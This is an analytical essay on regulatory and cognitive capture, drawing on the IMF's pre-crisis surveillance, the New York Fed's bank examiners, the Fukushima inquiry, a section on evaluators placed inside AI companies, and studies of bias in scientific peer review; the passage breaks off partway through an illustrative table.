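While the Federal Reserve was judging markets in its own country, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was reviewing them from outside. The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble and also monitors the economies of its members (187 in 2010), which it calls surveillance. For a country review, a team of IMF economists visits, discusses policy with the authorities (mainly the finance ministry and the central bank), and writes a report for the Fund's Executive Board, whose members represent the governments. When it reviewed the United States, the IMF was therefore overseeing other overseers, including the Fed. The Fund also reviews the world economy, mainly in two twice-yearly publications, the World Economic Outlook and the Global Financial Stability Report.

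The IMF has had an Independent Evaluation Office since 2001. In its 2011 report, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the office examined the Fund's surveillance from 2004 to 2007. Its team read public and internal documents, interviewed IMF staff, Board members and national officials, and drew on several surveys.

The evaluators found that the Fund had mostly failed to notice the growing risks and warn about them clearly, though they did not blame it for failing to predict the crisis. In April 2006, the Fund's two publications concluded that a slowing US housing market would probably do little harm to the financial sector, because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and lenders had securitised many of the loans. In July 2007, when subprime lenders were already failing, the Fund's staff still thought a "soft landing" was the most likely outcome for the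 US economy.

### Similar risks, different warnings

Nancy Wagner, who helped lead the evaluation (and is not the legal scholar who wrote about information capture), compared the Fund's messages to different countries. The table summarises part of her background paper, Wagner (2010), in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*.

| Country | What IMF staff told it before the crisis |
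|---|---|
| United States | Praised financial innovation and first analysed subprime lending in July 2007 |
| United Kingdom | Warned that house prices might fall, but considered only the effect on spending, not on banks |
| Ireland | Warned about lenders' exposure to an overheated property market, but called the outlook for the financial system positive |
| Spain | Warned about rapid credit growth and a possible housing downturn, but forecast a soft landing |
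| Switzerland | Warned about heavy borrowing by the two largest banks, but played this down in the main annual report |
| Iceland | Worried about an overheating economy, but said the banks could withstand large shocks |
| Latvia | Gave increasingly urgent warnings about overheating, economic imbalances and the banks |

The same unit of the Fund covered Ireland and the United Kingdom, so differences in staff training are unlikely to explain why it warned only the Irish that a property slump could hurt their banks. The Fund also praised Spain for making banks build up reserves against losses while lending was growing, but apparently never suggested this to the British or the Irish.

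This comparison comes close to the test of capture described earlier, in which overseers judge similar cases differently depending on who is being judged. But the cases were not identical, since emerging economies had suffered a series of crises in the 1990s and the Fund had good reason to watch them more closely. Its warnings were also best where a country had a large current account deficit, and so was borrowing heavily from abroad, which is a danger macroeconomists know how to look for.

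Fear of powerful governments can't be the whole explanation either. The Fund repeatedly told the United States, its largest shareholder, to cut its budget deficit, and warned that the dollar might collapse. Staff also reassured Iceland, which had very little power in the Fund, even though its banking sector had grown from about 100 per cent of national income in 2003 to almost 1,000 per cent. When the Board discussed Iceland in 2007, one member compared the country to a hedge fund, but the comparison had no effect on the Fund's surveillance.

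The Fund's advice to countries with cautious banks is better evidence that it had absorbed the American and British outlook, because staff used those two countries' systems as the standard for everyone else. They urged German banks to innovate and recommended that Japan develop markets in credit derivatives and asset-backed securities. Germany and Japan were among the Fund's largest shareholders, so staff were not simply saying what powerful members wanted to hear. In 2007, staff pointed out that Canada's conservative banks earned much less on their assets than US banks did. Two years later, after those banks had come through the crisis well, staff praised the strong regulation behind them.

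In 2001 the Fund began a confidential exercise to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. By September 2007 it had rated every emerging economy that later needed a new IMF programme as medium or high risk. That record is less impressive if it also gave that rating to many countries that never needed one. Some senior staff and Board members suggested in 2003–04 that the exercise should cover advanced economies, but the Fund didn't decide to include them until October 2008. Some senior staff told the evaluators that it would have been uncomfortable to inform the governments concerned. In 2009, when staff already knew which countries had got into trouble, they tried out a version for advanced economies on data from 2006, and it picked out the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland.

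### Groupthink

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office described the Fund's staff as a cohesive group of macroeconomists. Most shared the pre-crisis faith in market discipline and thought crises were unlikely in advanced economies. They also thought highly of DSGE models, even though these models neglected banks. The office called this groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group of similar people to reason within one framework without questioning its premises.

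In their formal reply, IMF staff (2011) objected that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". They pointed out that the people the evaluators praised for their foresight were macroeconomists with American or British doctorates, while most financial experts of other backgrounds had also missed the crisis. This is a fair objection to the idea that a more varied staff would have seen it coming. But it doesn't show that training was irrelevant, because a shared education can make one view much more common and still leave a few dissenters.

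The Fund also had dissenters, but they rarely changed what it told its members. Raghuram Rajan was the IMF's chief economist when he gave his 2005 warning at Jackson Hole. The Fund posted his speech on its website, but the speech did not influence its work programme or main publications. Most of those who discussed this with the evaluators said that colleagues had thought his scenario improbable, and some said that others resented his taking the lead on finance. In 2006, most of the staff who reviewed the Global Financial Stability Report, along with senior management and many Board members, doubted the report's claim that innovation was making the financial system more resilient.

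### Deference to national authorities

One reason may be that staff hesitated to contradict the central banks they were reviewing, which had more data about individual banks and employed many highly qualified economists. According to the evaluators, the Fund was sometimes "in awe of" the authorities' reputation and expertise. In the terms used earlier, this combines the status channel with dependence on information.

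The evaluators' wording on this point is inconsistent. Their main discussion calls it "perhaps a case of intellectual capture". The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's executive summary drops the "perhaps" and lists intellectual capture among the things that hindered the Fund. Nancy Wagner writes in her paper that many staff appeared to have been captured by the Fed and other central banks. Ruben Lamdany, who led the evaluation with her, returned to "perhaps" three years later in *Crisis Prevention and Management*.

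The caution is justified. The Fund's views of the US economy closely resembled the Fed's, but IMF economists could have reached them by learning from the same books, without deferring to anyone. The Fund's advice to Canada and Germany shows that staff held these views sincerely, but it doesn't show where they got them.

A former senior staff member gave a cruder explanation, that the departments responsible for countries were "unduly captured" by those countries. In this account, economists wrote analysis to justify a government's policies because their bosses wanted good relations with it, and the junior staff disliked doing it. This is capture through relationships but not cognitive capture, because the staff would have known what they were doing.

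### Fear and self-censorship

Several senior staff thought that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career". Others noticed that nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that turned out to be wrong. In a 2009 survey of a department covering countries hit hard by the crisis, just under half of the economists agreed that their ideas were listened to. One wrote that the department had praised a large country's policies for years and now had "egg on our face". An economist who kept quiet to protect her career might have disagreed with her colleagues completely, so this is a problem of incentives rather than outlook.

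Many staff also believed there were limits to how much they could criticise the largest shareholders. "You're owned by these governments," one former official said. Staff expected management to take a government's side in a dispute, and knew that governments had sometimes asked the Fund to replace members of its teams. They reported no overt pressure from the United States, though some other large advanced countries pressed them to tone down criticism.

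The evaluators found that the Board's confidential discussions largely matched the Fund's public messages. In the countries Nancy Wagner studied closely, staff raised much the same concerns in private as in public, with a few exceptions. This suggests that most staff believed their own reassurances. If they had recognised the danger and kept quiet in public, their confidential papers should have been gloomier than the published ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the largest shareholders sit on the Board and could read its papers, and national officials said that the Fund sometimes delivered sensitive warnings orally and kept no record.

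### Departments that did not share what they knew

The Global Financial Stability Report already contained some of the right warnings, including mentions of the spread of complex financial instruments and the danger that investors had become complacent. But in a staff survey, almost half of the respondents in the departments that review countries said they seldom or never used it, compared with only about a fifth for the World Economic Outlook. The most common reason was that the stability report didn't offer insights about particular countries. Other departments usually commented on country reports too late to change much.

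An economist reviewing Britain could therefore miss a risk that colleagues elsewhere in the Fund had written about, even if nobody had captured her. But the Fund's departments could cooperate when they were worried. In early 2007, five of them formed a working group on Latvia that monitored the economy closely and drew up contingency plans. So the failure to share information about the United States and Britain may have come partly from a belief that those countries were safe.

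### How the evaluators weighed the causes

The evaluators wrote that they relied on "subjective judgments" to assess the causes' relative importance. For the country reviews, Nancy Wagner roughly ranked analytical weaknesses first, followed by organisational barriers, internal management and political constraints. Analytical weaknesses included groupthink and intellectual capture as well as poor models. Neither assessment used calculated weights, and several of the causes overlap.

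The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office checked what people told it by comparing interviews, documents and surveys, and gave more credence to findings that several sources supported. It discarded unusual views unless it found further evidence for them. This is sensible when establishing facts, but people who work together and have discussed the same failure for two years are not independent witnesses. The rule is also slightly awkward for a study of groupthink, since the unusual view might be right. Interviewees also had reasons to favour some explanations. For example, an economist who had missed the crisis might prefer to recall that she had been afraid to speak.

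### Why lack of data was not the main cause

Many people at the Fund blamed missing data. The evaluators accepted that this was a problem but gave several reasons for thinking it secondary:

- Staff had ignored or misread data they already had on credit growth, borrowing by financial firms and household debt.
- In April 2008 the Fund estimated that financial losses could reach a trillion dollars, with no better access to data than before.
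- Missing data had not stopped staff from warning emerging economies, where figures were often scarcer.
- Teams reviewing advanced economies usually got the information they asked for, and it is unclear what they would have done with more, given how they thought about finance.

Nancy Wagner also noticed a double standard. Staff praised securitisation for spreading risk even though nobody knew who held that risk, but they wanted hard-to-obtain data before suggesting that securitisation might be dangerous.

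IMF staff replied that better data on banks' hidden exposures, and on the links between banks, could have shown whether securitisation was dispersing risk or concentrating it. They also thought the evaluators should have given more weight to supervisors' refusal to share information. The IMF's Executive Board (2011) broadly accepted the evaluation, but many members agreed with the staff that the lack of data had been a concern.

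The staff's objection weakens the point about April 2008, because by then the fall in the market had revealed much about where the losses were. But it doesn't answer Nancy Wagner's point. If the data couldn't settle whether securitisation was dangerous, staff should have admitted to governments that they didn't know, instead of saying that securitisation made the system safer.

### Staff turnover

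The evaluators found that rapid staff turnover also weakened the Fund's surveillance, although overseers who stay too long with the people they check may come to think like them. New team members were always catching up on a country's circumstances, which made it harder for them to propose alternatives to its policies. Those working on countries with complex financial systems said they felt uncomfortable raising difficult issues on their first visit. The IMF had no team leader for Iceland for about six months after the country's 2007 review, although outside analysts were already worried about its banks. Job cuts in 2007–08 made the turnover worse, and the whole team changed for some countries.

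The national authorities often complained about turnover, but they might simply have preferred reviewers they knew. The staff's own unease on first visits is stronger evidence that turnover was a problem. A newcomer depends heavily on what officials tell her, so she may defer to them before she has had time to grow fond of them. High turnover also didn't prevent the eagerness to please governments that some staff described, probably because it came from their managers rather than from long acquaintance with officials. Rotating staff may therefore not cure capture.

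### The response and what changed

In 2011, the IMF's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, called the failure to warn "a humbling fact" and broadly endorsed the recommendations. He suggested letting outside experts, including known critics, comment on staff reports before the Board discussed them. But staff thought the separate risk assessment unit that the evaluators had proposed would duplicate newer exercises, and a number of Board members agreed. Staff also warned that emphasising risks more often could produce false alarms and make governments less likely to listen.

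The Fund had begun some reforms before the evaluation appeared. In September 2010 it made its in-depth assessments of financial stability compulsory for the 25 most important financial sectors. They had been voluntary, and the United States had declined repeated requests for one from 2004 to 2007. Compulsory assessments prevent such refusals, but they do not stop assessors from sharing the outlook of those they assess. A follow-up assessment of Britain in 2006 concluded that its banks were among the strongest in the advanced world.

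There was also reason to doubt that the reforms would last. Lamdany showed that earlier reviews had made many of the same complaints. A 1999 external evaluation had called for more outside experience to counter "insularity and conformity", and a 2005 review had criticised the separation between departments. Nancy Wagner observed that the Fund had taken similar steps after the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, and that these should have helped it foresee the next crisis.

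Later documents show only partial progress. In *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014), the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office still listed the even-handed treatment of countries as a recurring issue. After the office examined financial surveillance again, the managing director acknowledged in the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* that country reviews needed deeper financial analysis and staff needed more financial expertise.

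Lamdany saw another difficulty in the Fund's closer work after 2008 with groups of governments, including the G20, a group of large economies. This work gave the Fund's advice more influence, but some members doubted that the Fund could treat every country equally while working so closely with a few.

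## Inquiries and interviews: overseers who work alongside the overseen

The IMF's economists visited a country, wrote their report and went home. The Federal Reserve stations teams of examiners inside the largest American banks, where they may stay for several years. An examiner on site can get a question answered the same day and learn how the business works. But she has to keep working with the same bankers, and she depends on their goodwill for whatever the documents leave out. Her presence on site therefore strengthens two channels of capture, relationships and dependence on information.

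Most of the evidence about these teams comes from people who were there, through inquiries, interviews and one set of secret recordings. Witnesses can describe how a finding gets softened, which a table of ratings can't show. But investigators and interviewers chose whom to ask, and most witnesses spoke after a disaster, when they already knew which warnings had mattered.

### The Beim review

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (New York Fed) supervises many of the largest Wall Street firms. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former investment banker, to find out what the bank should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked with eight of the bank's senior officers and could question anyone. His report says he interviewed about two dozen employees, though the investigative newsroom ProPublica says dozens. The report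 was meant to stay secret, so Beim's team saw no reason to hold back. It became public in 2011 only because the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis posted it online among hundreds of other documents.

The employees said that officers deferred to their superiors, "similar to an army", and that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, so they looked for problems less aggressively and didn't follow them up forcefully. Many were afraid to speak up. Managers wanted consensus, and findings grew weaker as they passed through layers of vetting. Some examiners complained that the "relationship managers" stationed at each bank acted as gatekeepers and shielded it from the Fed's own risk specialists. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim says that senior officers were embarrassed by this remark and asked him to delete it, but he refused.

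Examiners' deference to their managers is different from capture by a bank, but it can make capture easier. The bank then needs to win over only a few people at the top. The examiners may still see the problem but keep quiet, like the IMF economists who wanted to protect their careers. Beim also told ProPublica that officials held long presentations about the growing risks before the crisis, but that none of the meetings ended with a decision to act.

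As at the IMF, staff who had missed the danger had a reason to blame the culture. Those who feared their bosses may also have held back, because Beim's eight colleagues were senior officers. But the staff were criticising their own employer in a document they expected to stay confidential, which gives the criticism some weight.

Explaining the deference to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of David O. Beim*, Beim (2014) distinguished a "strong form" of capture, in which regulators give companies benefits they want, from a "weak form", in which regulators don't strictly enforce rules that companies dislike. He had found a great deal of the weak form but no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. He attributed the weak form partly to career incentives, because he believed that all bright mid-career regulators hope for a good job at a regulated company.

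Beim also blamed the banks' greater knowledge. Around 1980, when he ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, the New York Fed sent a team to learn about swaps, a new kind of derivative. He spent several hours explaining them, but the officials still understood them far less well than his own staff did. Beim thinks regulators can demand data but not insight into what the data mean, which bankers offer only to people they get on with. On this explanation, examiners would defer because they need that insight to do their job, rather than for their own benefit, as the career explanation implies.

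### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Beim had urged the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who would speak up, even at the risk of getting "disruptive personalities". Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with rules, joined the Fed in October 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs. Worried by what she saw there, she bought a small recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman and had been one of Beim's eight colleagues, fired her in May 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts from the recordings in September 2014.

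One of the main episodes concerned Goldman's deal with the Spanish bank Santander, which needed to show regulators that it had enough capital. Santander moved some shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then return them, for a fee that Silva put at $40 million. Silva called the deal "legal but shady" and told his team he wanted to keep Goldman nervous. Segarra had found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a statement of "no objection" from the New York Fed. When the team met Goldman's executives, one of them said the clause was there for the firm's own benefit, and the examiners moved on.

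Afterwards a Fed lawyer praised Goldman's thoroughness, and an examiner worried that the team had been too tough on the bank, which might then volunteer less about such deals. The law obliges banks to supply information when the New York Fed asks for it. But if Beim is right about insight, the examiner's worry was reasonable, because a resentful bank could hand over the documents and explain nothing. His remark is unusually direct evidence that dependence on information can restrain an overseer. The recordings don't show that the restraint brought the Fed any benefit. The team discussed sending Goldman a letter of concern, but it isn't clear whether anyone did.

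Other things held the team back. Silva said that the New York Fed's general counsel had "reined me in" because he didn't want the Fed to claim powers it lacked. That legal judgement might have been right. Silva also told his team that in September 2008 the spreading panic had frightened him so much that he vomited, and how disappointed he was that Goldman's executives had at first refused to help save Lehman. He said he was telling them this so they could push back against his biases. Someone with those memories might avoid upsetting a large bank even if he felt no affection for it.

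Beim offered the Senate a different explanation. Silva had left in 2013 for GE Capital, and Beim asked how such an opportunity could not have been at the back of Silva's mind. But this is a guess about Silva's motives, and his fear of another panic fits the recordings at least as well.

### The dispute over Goldman's conflicts policy

Segarra's main task was to decide whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met Federal Reserve guidance. In December 2011 a Goldman executive told examiners that there was "no one policy per se". The following April Segarra asked the executive responsible for conflicts whether the bank had a definition of a conflict of interest, and the executive said no. Compliance specialists from the Fed's teams at other banks agreed that Goldman fell short, according to Segarra and another examiner.

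Then a colleague on the Goldman team pointed out that the bank's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Silva told Segarra that her claim was not credible. He asked her to say instead that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" that it had to improve dramatically. She refused, but said that her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings. A week later he fired her, saying that the New York Fed no longer trusted her not to substitute her own judgement for everyone else's.

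Silva's wording was critical of Goldman and may have been more accurate than hers, although two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code did not meet the guidance. The stronger evidence of a problem is that he wanted her to change the finding before she submitted it. Beim's interviewees had described findings being weakened in the same way in the process of reaching consensus.

Her other manager, Johnathon Kim, had praised her work in February but told her to be more "relational". He also advised her to say "definitely" only when others agreed. The recordings partly support his criticism, since she sometimes interrupted people and could be blunt. A former colleague told ProPublica that her questions were occasionally embarrassing but all needed to be asked.

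Segarra, who had worked for Citigroup and Société Générale, used what she had seen at other banks to challenge her colleagues' favourable view of Goldman's compliance. The Dutch survey's findings might have led one to expect her to identify with bankers, but the survey found only a weak average tendency, which one person's case can't refute. Still, experience of several firms may give an overseer a standard of comparison that long attachment to one firm takes away.

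The recordings have a great advantage over Beim's interviews because they are free of hindsight. But the 46 hours of recordings cover only about 4 per cent of Segarra's working time, assuming she worked 40 hours a week for 29 weeks. She decided when to record, and journalists then selected what to publish. The New York Fed said that it dismissed her entirely on performance grounds and rejected the allegations about its integrity. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and pointed out that Segarra had unsuccessfully interviewed for jobs there.

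### What the courts decided

Segarra sued the New York Fed, Silva, Kim and a third colleague in October 2013. The New York Fed asked the judge to remove parts of her complaint from public view because they contained confidential supervisory information, according to its letter to the court. Such secrecy protects banks from panics that an examiner's doubts might set off, but also makes it hard for outsiders to judge examiners.

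The judge dismissed *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014). The law Segarra relied on protects employees who provide information about, among other things, a possible violation of a "law or regulation". She had reported that Goldman didn't follow a Federal Reserve letter on managing compliance risk, and the judge held that such guidance is not a law or regulation. The judge also held that refusing to alter a finding doesn't count as providing information, though a request to alter it could help show why somebody was fired.

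At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then give her a remedy. The judge therefore did not decide whether Goldman had an adequate policy or why Segarra lost her job. The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal, rejecting her claims against the three colleagues in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015) and her claim against the bank in a short order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015).

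The outcome matters for other examiners because much of what they assess, such as whether a bank manages its risks well, is covered by guidance. This statute gives little protection to an examiner who reports only that a bank has ignored guidance. The trial judge also noted that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't cover what government employees say as part of their official duties. An examiner who knew this would have another reason to accept the consensus.

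### The New York Fed's reply

In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Dudley (2014) told the same Senate hearing that the New York Fed had acted on many of Beim's recommendations. Examiners still moved to another institution after three to five years, and they now spent more time at headquarters. Since 2009 the Federal Reserve had taken 36 public enforcement actions against institutions that the New York Fed supervised, with $1.2 billion in fines. These numbers show that it was willing to punish banks, but they don't measure how many weaker findings were dropped before anyone acted on them.

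Beim had wanted managers to rate employees on their "willingness to contradict me". Dudley said that the bank rated examiners on their engagement with colleagues and their willingness to share insights, a milder test. Segarra shared her insights freely, but her managers complained about how she engaged with colleagues.

The two men also disagreed about who should decide. A committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve System now made the most important decisions about the largest firms, and the New York Fed supplied only three of its 16 members. Dudley regarded this as a safeguard, because winning over one Reserve Bank would not be enough to settle a decision. Beim thought it was a mistake to move authority to Washington, and wanted junior officers to have more responsibility. A distant committee has no daily ties to Goldman, but it relies mainly on what the Fed's team at Goldman sends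 it. Dudley acknowledged part of this difficulty when he said that the Fed would review how differing views reached decision-makers.

### The Fukushima inquiry

The Fukushima inquiry gave more weight to the gap in knowledge that Beim had noticed as a banker. After an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in March 2011, Japan's parliament set up its first independent commission, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). Its ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers, two doctors and a local resident. They held 900 hours of hearings and visited nuclear plants nine times, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

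The commission reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was "manmade", the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator as regulatory capture. In a passage that Scientific American quotes, the commission said the regulators knew that plants needed strengthening to meet new guidelines, but left it to the operator to act.

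*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* traced the capture to the regulators' lack of expertise. In one case it describes, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told operators that they needn't plan for a long loss of all power, because it was improbable, and then asked them to write the report explaining why. The inquiry had to use its legal powers to get the evidence, which voluntary interviews might never have revealed.

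The commission gave career ties a much smaller place in its explanation. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in his introduction that Japan had assigned nuclear regulation to the same bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power, and that officials put their organisation's interests ahead of public safety. He didn't mention officials' hopes of later jobs in the industry. The commission also blamed organisational and regulatory systems rather than the competence of particular individuals, as quoted in beSpacific's *Report*. This is consistent with its complaint about expertise, since a capable official may still lack the knowledge to check a reactor operator's calculations.

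The regulators' ignorance explains why they might have believed TEPCO, but collusion implies that they knew better. An official who asks a company to write the justification for a decision already made has stopped checking, which is different from relying on the company's superior knowledge. The commission's evidence therefore suggests that dependence on TEPCO for information and a shared interest in keeping the plants running both contributed, but it doesn't show how much each did.

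Kurokawa went further and blamed Japanese culture, including reflexive obedience, a reluctance to question authority, and "groupism". He thought that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. This explanation is hard to test with one accident in one country. It is also incomplete, because a habit of obeying authority should have made TEPCO obey its regulators. It better explains why officials didn't challenge a national policy of expanding nuclear power.

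The other Fukushima inquiries provide a partial check on the commission's choice of witnesses. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares four investigations, set up by different sponsors amid suspicions of bias, and finds that they largely agreed on the main problems. All four took place after the accident, though, so their agreement can't correct for hindsight.

### Asking insiders whether capture exists

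The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, sponsored interviews that weren't prompted by a failure at one institution. Outside consultants interviewed financial regulators, chief executives, lawyers, and compliance and risk officers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Asia, and promised them anonymity. *Corrupt or Collaborative?* (Cherry and Dannhauser 2016) reports that respondents disagreed about whether capture existed and how far it went, but most didn't think it was persistent or harmful. They offered few examples, and a majority thought the media and anecdotes had exaggerated it. Americans in particular worried more about pressure from Congress than about the industry's direct influence on regulators.

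Most respondents accepted that personal relationships between regulators and firms mattered, but also said that good arguments swayed regulators. They generally thought that more contact produced better regulation. Many believed that relations had become less collaborative since the crisis.

These answers are weak evidence about capture, because they came from the regulators and the people they regulate, and captured regulators would sincerely give the same answers as independent ones. The study also defined capture as corruption of the regulatory process, and few people would call themselves or colleagues they respect corrupt. Under that definition, a regulator who had come to think like a banker through years of friendly, honest contact could truthfully say she hadn't been captured.

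Despite this, Cherry and Dannhauser recommended that regulators and firms keep audio or video recordings of their dealings as part of the public record. That would give outsiders something like Segarra's tapes without anybody choosing which conversations to record. It might also lead both sides to have their franker conversations where they aren't recorded.

### Evaluators of AI companies

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asking whether and how the industry was trying to capture US regulation of general-purpose AI systems. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 described advocacy. Ten named the capture of academic research, and nine named information management. Seven named cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to the industry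 because of its prestige.

Seven of the 17 experts, about 41 per cent, brought up the influence of status, but that figure doesn't measure the share of decisions or officials that status influences. Some of the other ten may not have thought of it, and lobbying is much easier to notice than admiration. The figures for academic research and information are also relevant, because companies that shape what researchers study can give officials an industry outlook without meeting them. Unlike most of the CFA Institute's respondents, these experts were mainly describing other people's susceptibility, which may be easier to admit than their own.

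The study was about policymakers, but AI companies may soon have overseers working inside them too. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for AI companies to embed evaluators from outside organisations in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, who heads Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, had pledged to match the commitment.

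An evaluator inside a company could watch a model's development and question the people doing it, instead of testing only what the company provides. But she would have less legal power than a bank examiner. Goldman could not lawfully refuse the New York Fed's requests for information, whereas a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can usually decide how much to show them and whether to renew the arrangement. Evaluators who wanted to keep their access would have the same reason to be agreeable as the examiner who didn't want to discourage Goldman from disclosing information.

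The strength of that pressure will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, who can remove them, what they may see, and whether they can publish a finding that the company disputes. Segarra's dispute was with her own managers, which suggests that evaluators may need protection from their employer as well as from the company, especially if the employer values its access to it.

No published study appears to have measured capture among these evaluators, and by early October the pledges were less than four weeks old. Researchers could begin by comparing each evaluator's first draft with the version written after the company and her managers have commented. If objections regularly became weaker without new evidence, that would be the pattern Beim's interviewees described. The comparison would miss any fault that the evaluator never wrote down because she had learned to build AI systems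 the same way as the people she was checking.

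## Closeness between reviewer and author in scientific peer review

An evaluator who learned to build AI systems alongside the people she checks is in much the same position as a scientific reviewer. Journals ask specialists to judge manuscripts before publication, and public funders ask them to rank proposals. The people best able to judge research usually work on the same subject as its author and may know her personally.

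Peer review is a better setting than bank supervision for testing the effects of closeness. Several reviewers often score the same manuscript, so researchers can compare the scores of reviewers who are close to the author with those of reviewers who are not. Journals and funders record the scores, and publication databases show who has worked with whom. An applicant's later publications and citations also give a rough idea of which reviewers judged her well.

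A reviewer may have a personal tie to an author, such as a shared department or a paper they wrote together. She may also have what researchers call intellectual proximity, meaning that she works on the same topic, uses the same methods or belongs to the same school of thought. The two often coincide because scientists tend to collaborate with people who work as they do. But a personal tie may lead a reviewer to do a friend a favour, while a shared school of thought may lead her to believe sincerely that the author is right.

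### Cognitive particularism

In 1991 the sociologists Travis and Collins described committees they had observed awarding physics grants for a British research council. Critics of peer review usually complained of cronyism, in which reviewers favour friends or people from their own university. Travis and Collins thought this would do little to change the overall direction of science. They were more concerned about "cognitive particularism", in which reviewers favour work that takes their own side on a contested question. This can leave a whole line of research short of money.

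In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) quote one committee member who described the referees as "a club". Another noticed that all the reports on one application came from a single camp, and asked for others because the referees "belonged to a mutual admiration society".

These remarks show that some members knew about the camps and tried to correct for them. But observing a few committees can't show how often the correction failed. A committee drawn entirely from one camp would be the worst case and also the hardest to observe, because nobody on it would object.

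### Personal ties and schools of thought

Most early studies counted a reviewer and an applicant as connected if they belonged to the same institution. In a Swedish competition for medical fellowships, Wennerås and Wold found that connected applicants scored 0.22 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. A later study of the same competition put the bonus at 15 per cent. Researchers found similar favouritism in Italian academic promotions and slight favouritism in Korean research grants.

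The bonus that applicants get from reviewers close to them isn't necessarily a bias, since a colleague may know that an applicant finishes what she starts. Laband and Piette (1994) studied economics journals and found that articles whose authors shared an employer or doctoral university with the editor averaged about four more citations than other articles. If the editors were merely doing favours, the papers they published by their connections should have been weaker than those by strangers.

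Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore chose a setting where private knowledge should matter less. They analysed reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers only whether finished work is scientifically valid, not whether it is important. It also accepts about 70 per cent of submissions and has almost unlimited space, so a reviewer does little to help a friend by keeping out competing papers.

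The researchers scored each recommendation from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept) and measured closeness by steps in the network of co-authors. A reviewer who had published with one of a manuscript's authors was one step away, and a reviewer who had published with a co-author of one of those authors was two steps away. In the first round, reviewers at one step scored a manuscript 0.42 points higher on average than reviewers of the same manuscript who were at least three steps away. The gap was 0.23 points in a regression that allowed for the reviewers' prominence. In a related model, close reviewers recommended rejection about 7 per cent of the time and the most distant ones about 20 per cent.

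Reviewers two steps away from an author have little to gain from favouring someone they may never have met, but they were still about 0.09 points more generous than more distant reviewers. Teplitskiy and colleagues take this as a sign that schools of thought, and not just nepotism, contribute to the favouritism.

This is plausible, since a scientist may want to please the friends of her friends, but the evidence for it is thin. In later rounds the gradual pattern broke down. Co-authors were 0.30 points more generous than reviewers two steps away, but in the other comparisons the more distant reviewer was slightly more generous. By then the reviewers could see one another's reports, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Authors could also suggest reviewers, and had suggested more than half of the co-authors who reviewed them. If they chose colleagues who already liked their work,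 the effect of closeness will look larger than it is.

Reviewers of the same manuscript also agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), even though they were supposed to judge validity alone. Teplitskiy and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they couldn't tell whether the close reviewers were too kind or the distant ones too harsh.

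### How to separate bias from information

The economist Danielle Li did find a measure of quality in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), a study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of active scientists score each application, and the NIH then funds applications almost entirely in order of score until the money runs out. Li quotes a reviewer from the field of neurotoxicology who wrote that on such a committee he thinks "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

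The 2013 draft *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* models a committee that wants to fund an application only if its quality is above some bar, U. The committee relies on a reviewer who sees an imperfect sign of that quality. If the application is unrelated to her own work, she recommends it when she expects its quality to exceed U. If it is related, she sees a clearer sign, but she also gains something, B, whenever the committee funds work in her area, so she recommends it when she expects its quality to exceed U − B. If B is too large, the committee learns nothing from her recommendation and ignores it.

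Researchers can't measure B by checking whether related applications succeed more often, as an invented example shows. Suppose application quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the committee's bar is 1, which about one application in six clears. Differences in quality explain 25 per cent of the variation in an unrelated reviewer's impressions and 64 per cent of the variation in a related reviewer's. Each reviewer knows how reliable her impressions are and discounts them accordingly. The biased reviewer lowers the bar to 0.5. The table gives the percentage of applications that each reviewer would recommend.

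| Quality of the application | Unrelated reviewer | Related, unbiased | Related, biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (2) | 12 | 72 | 95 |
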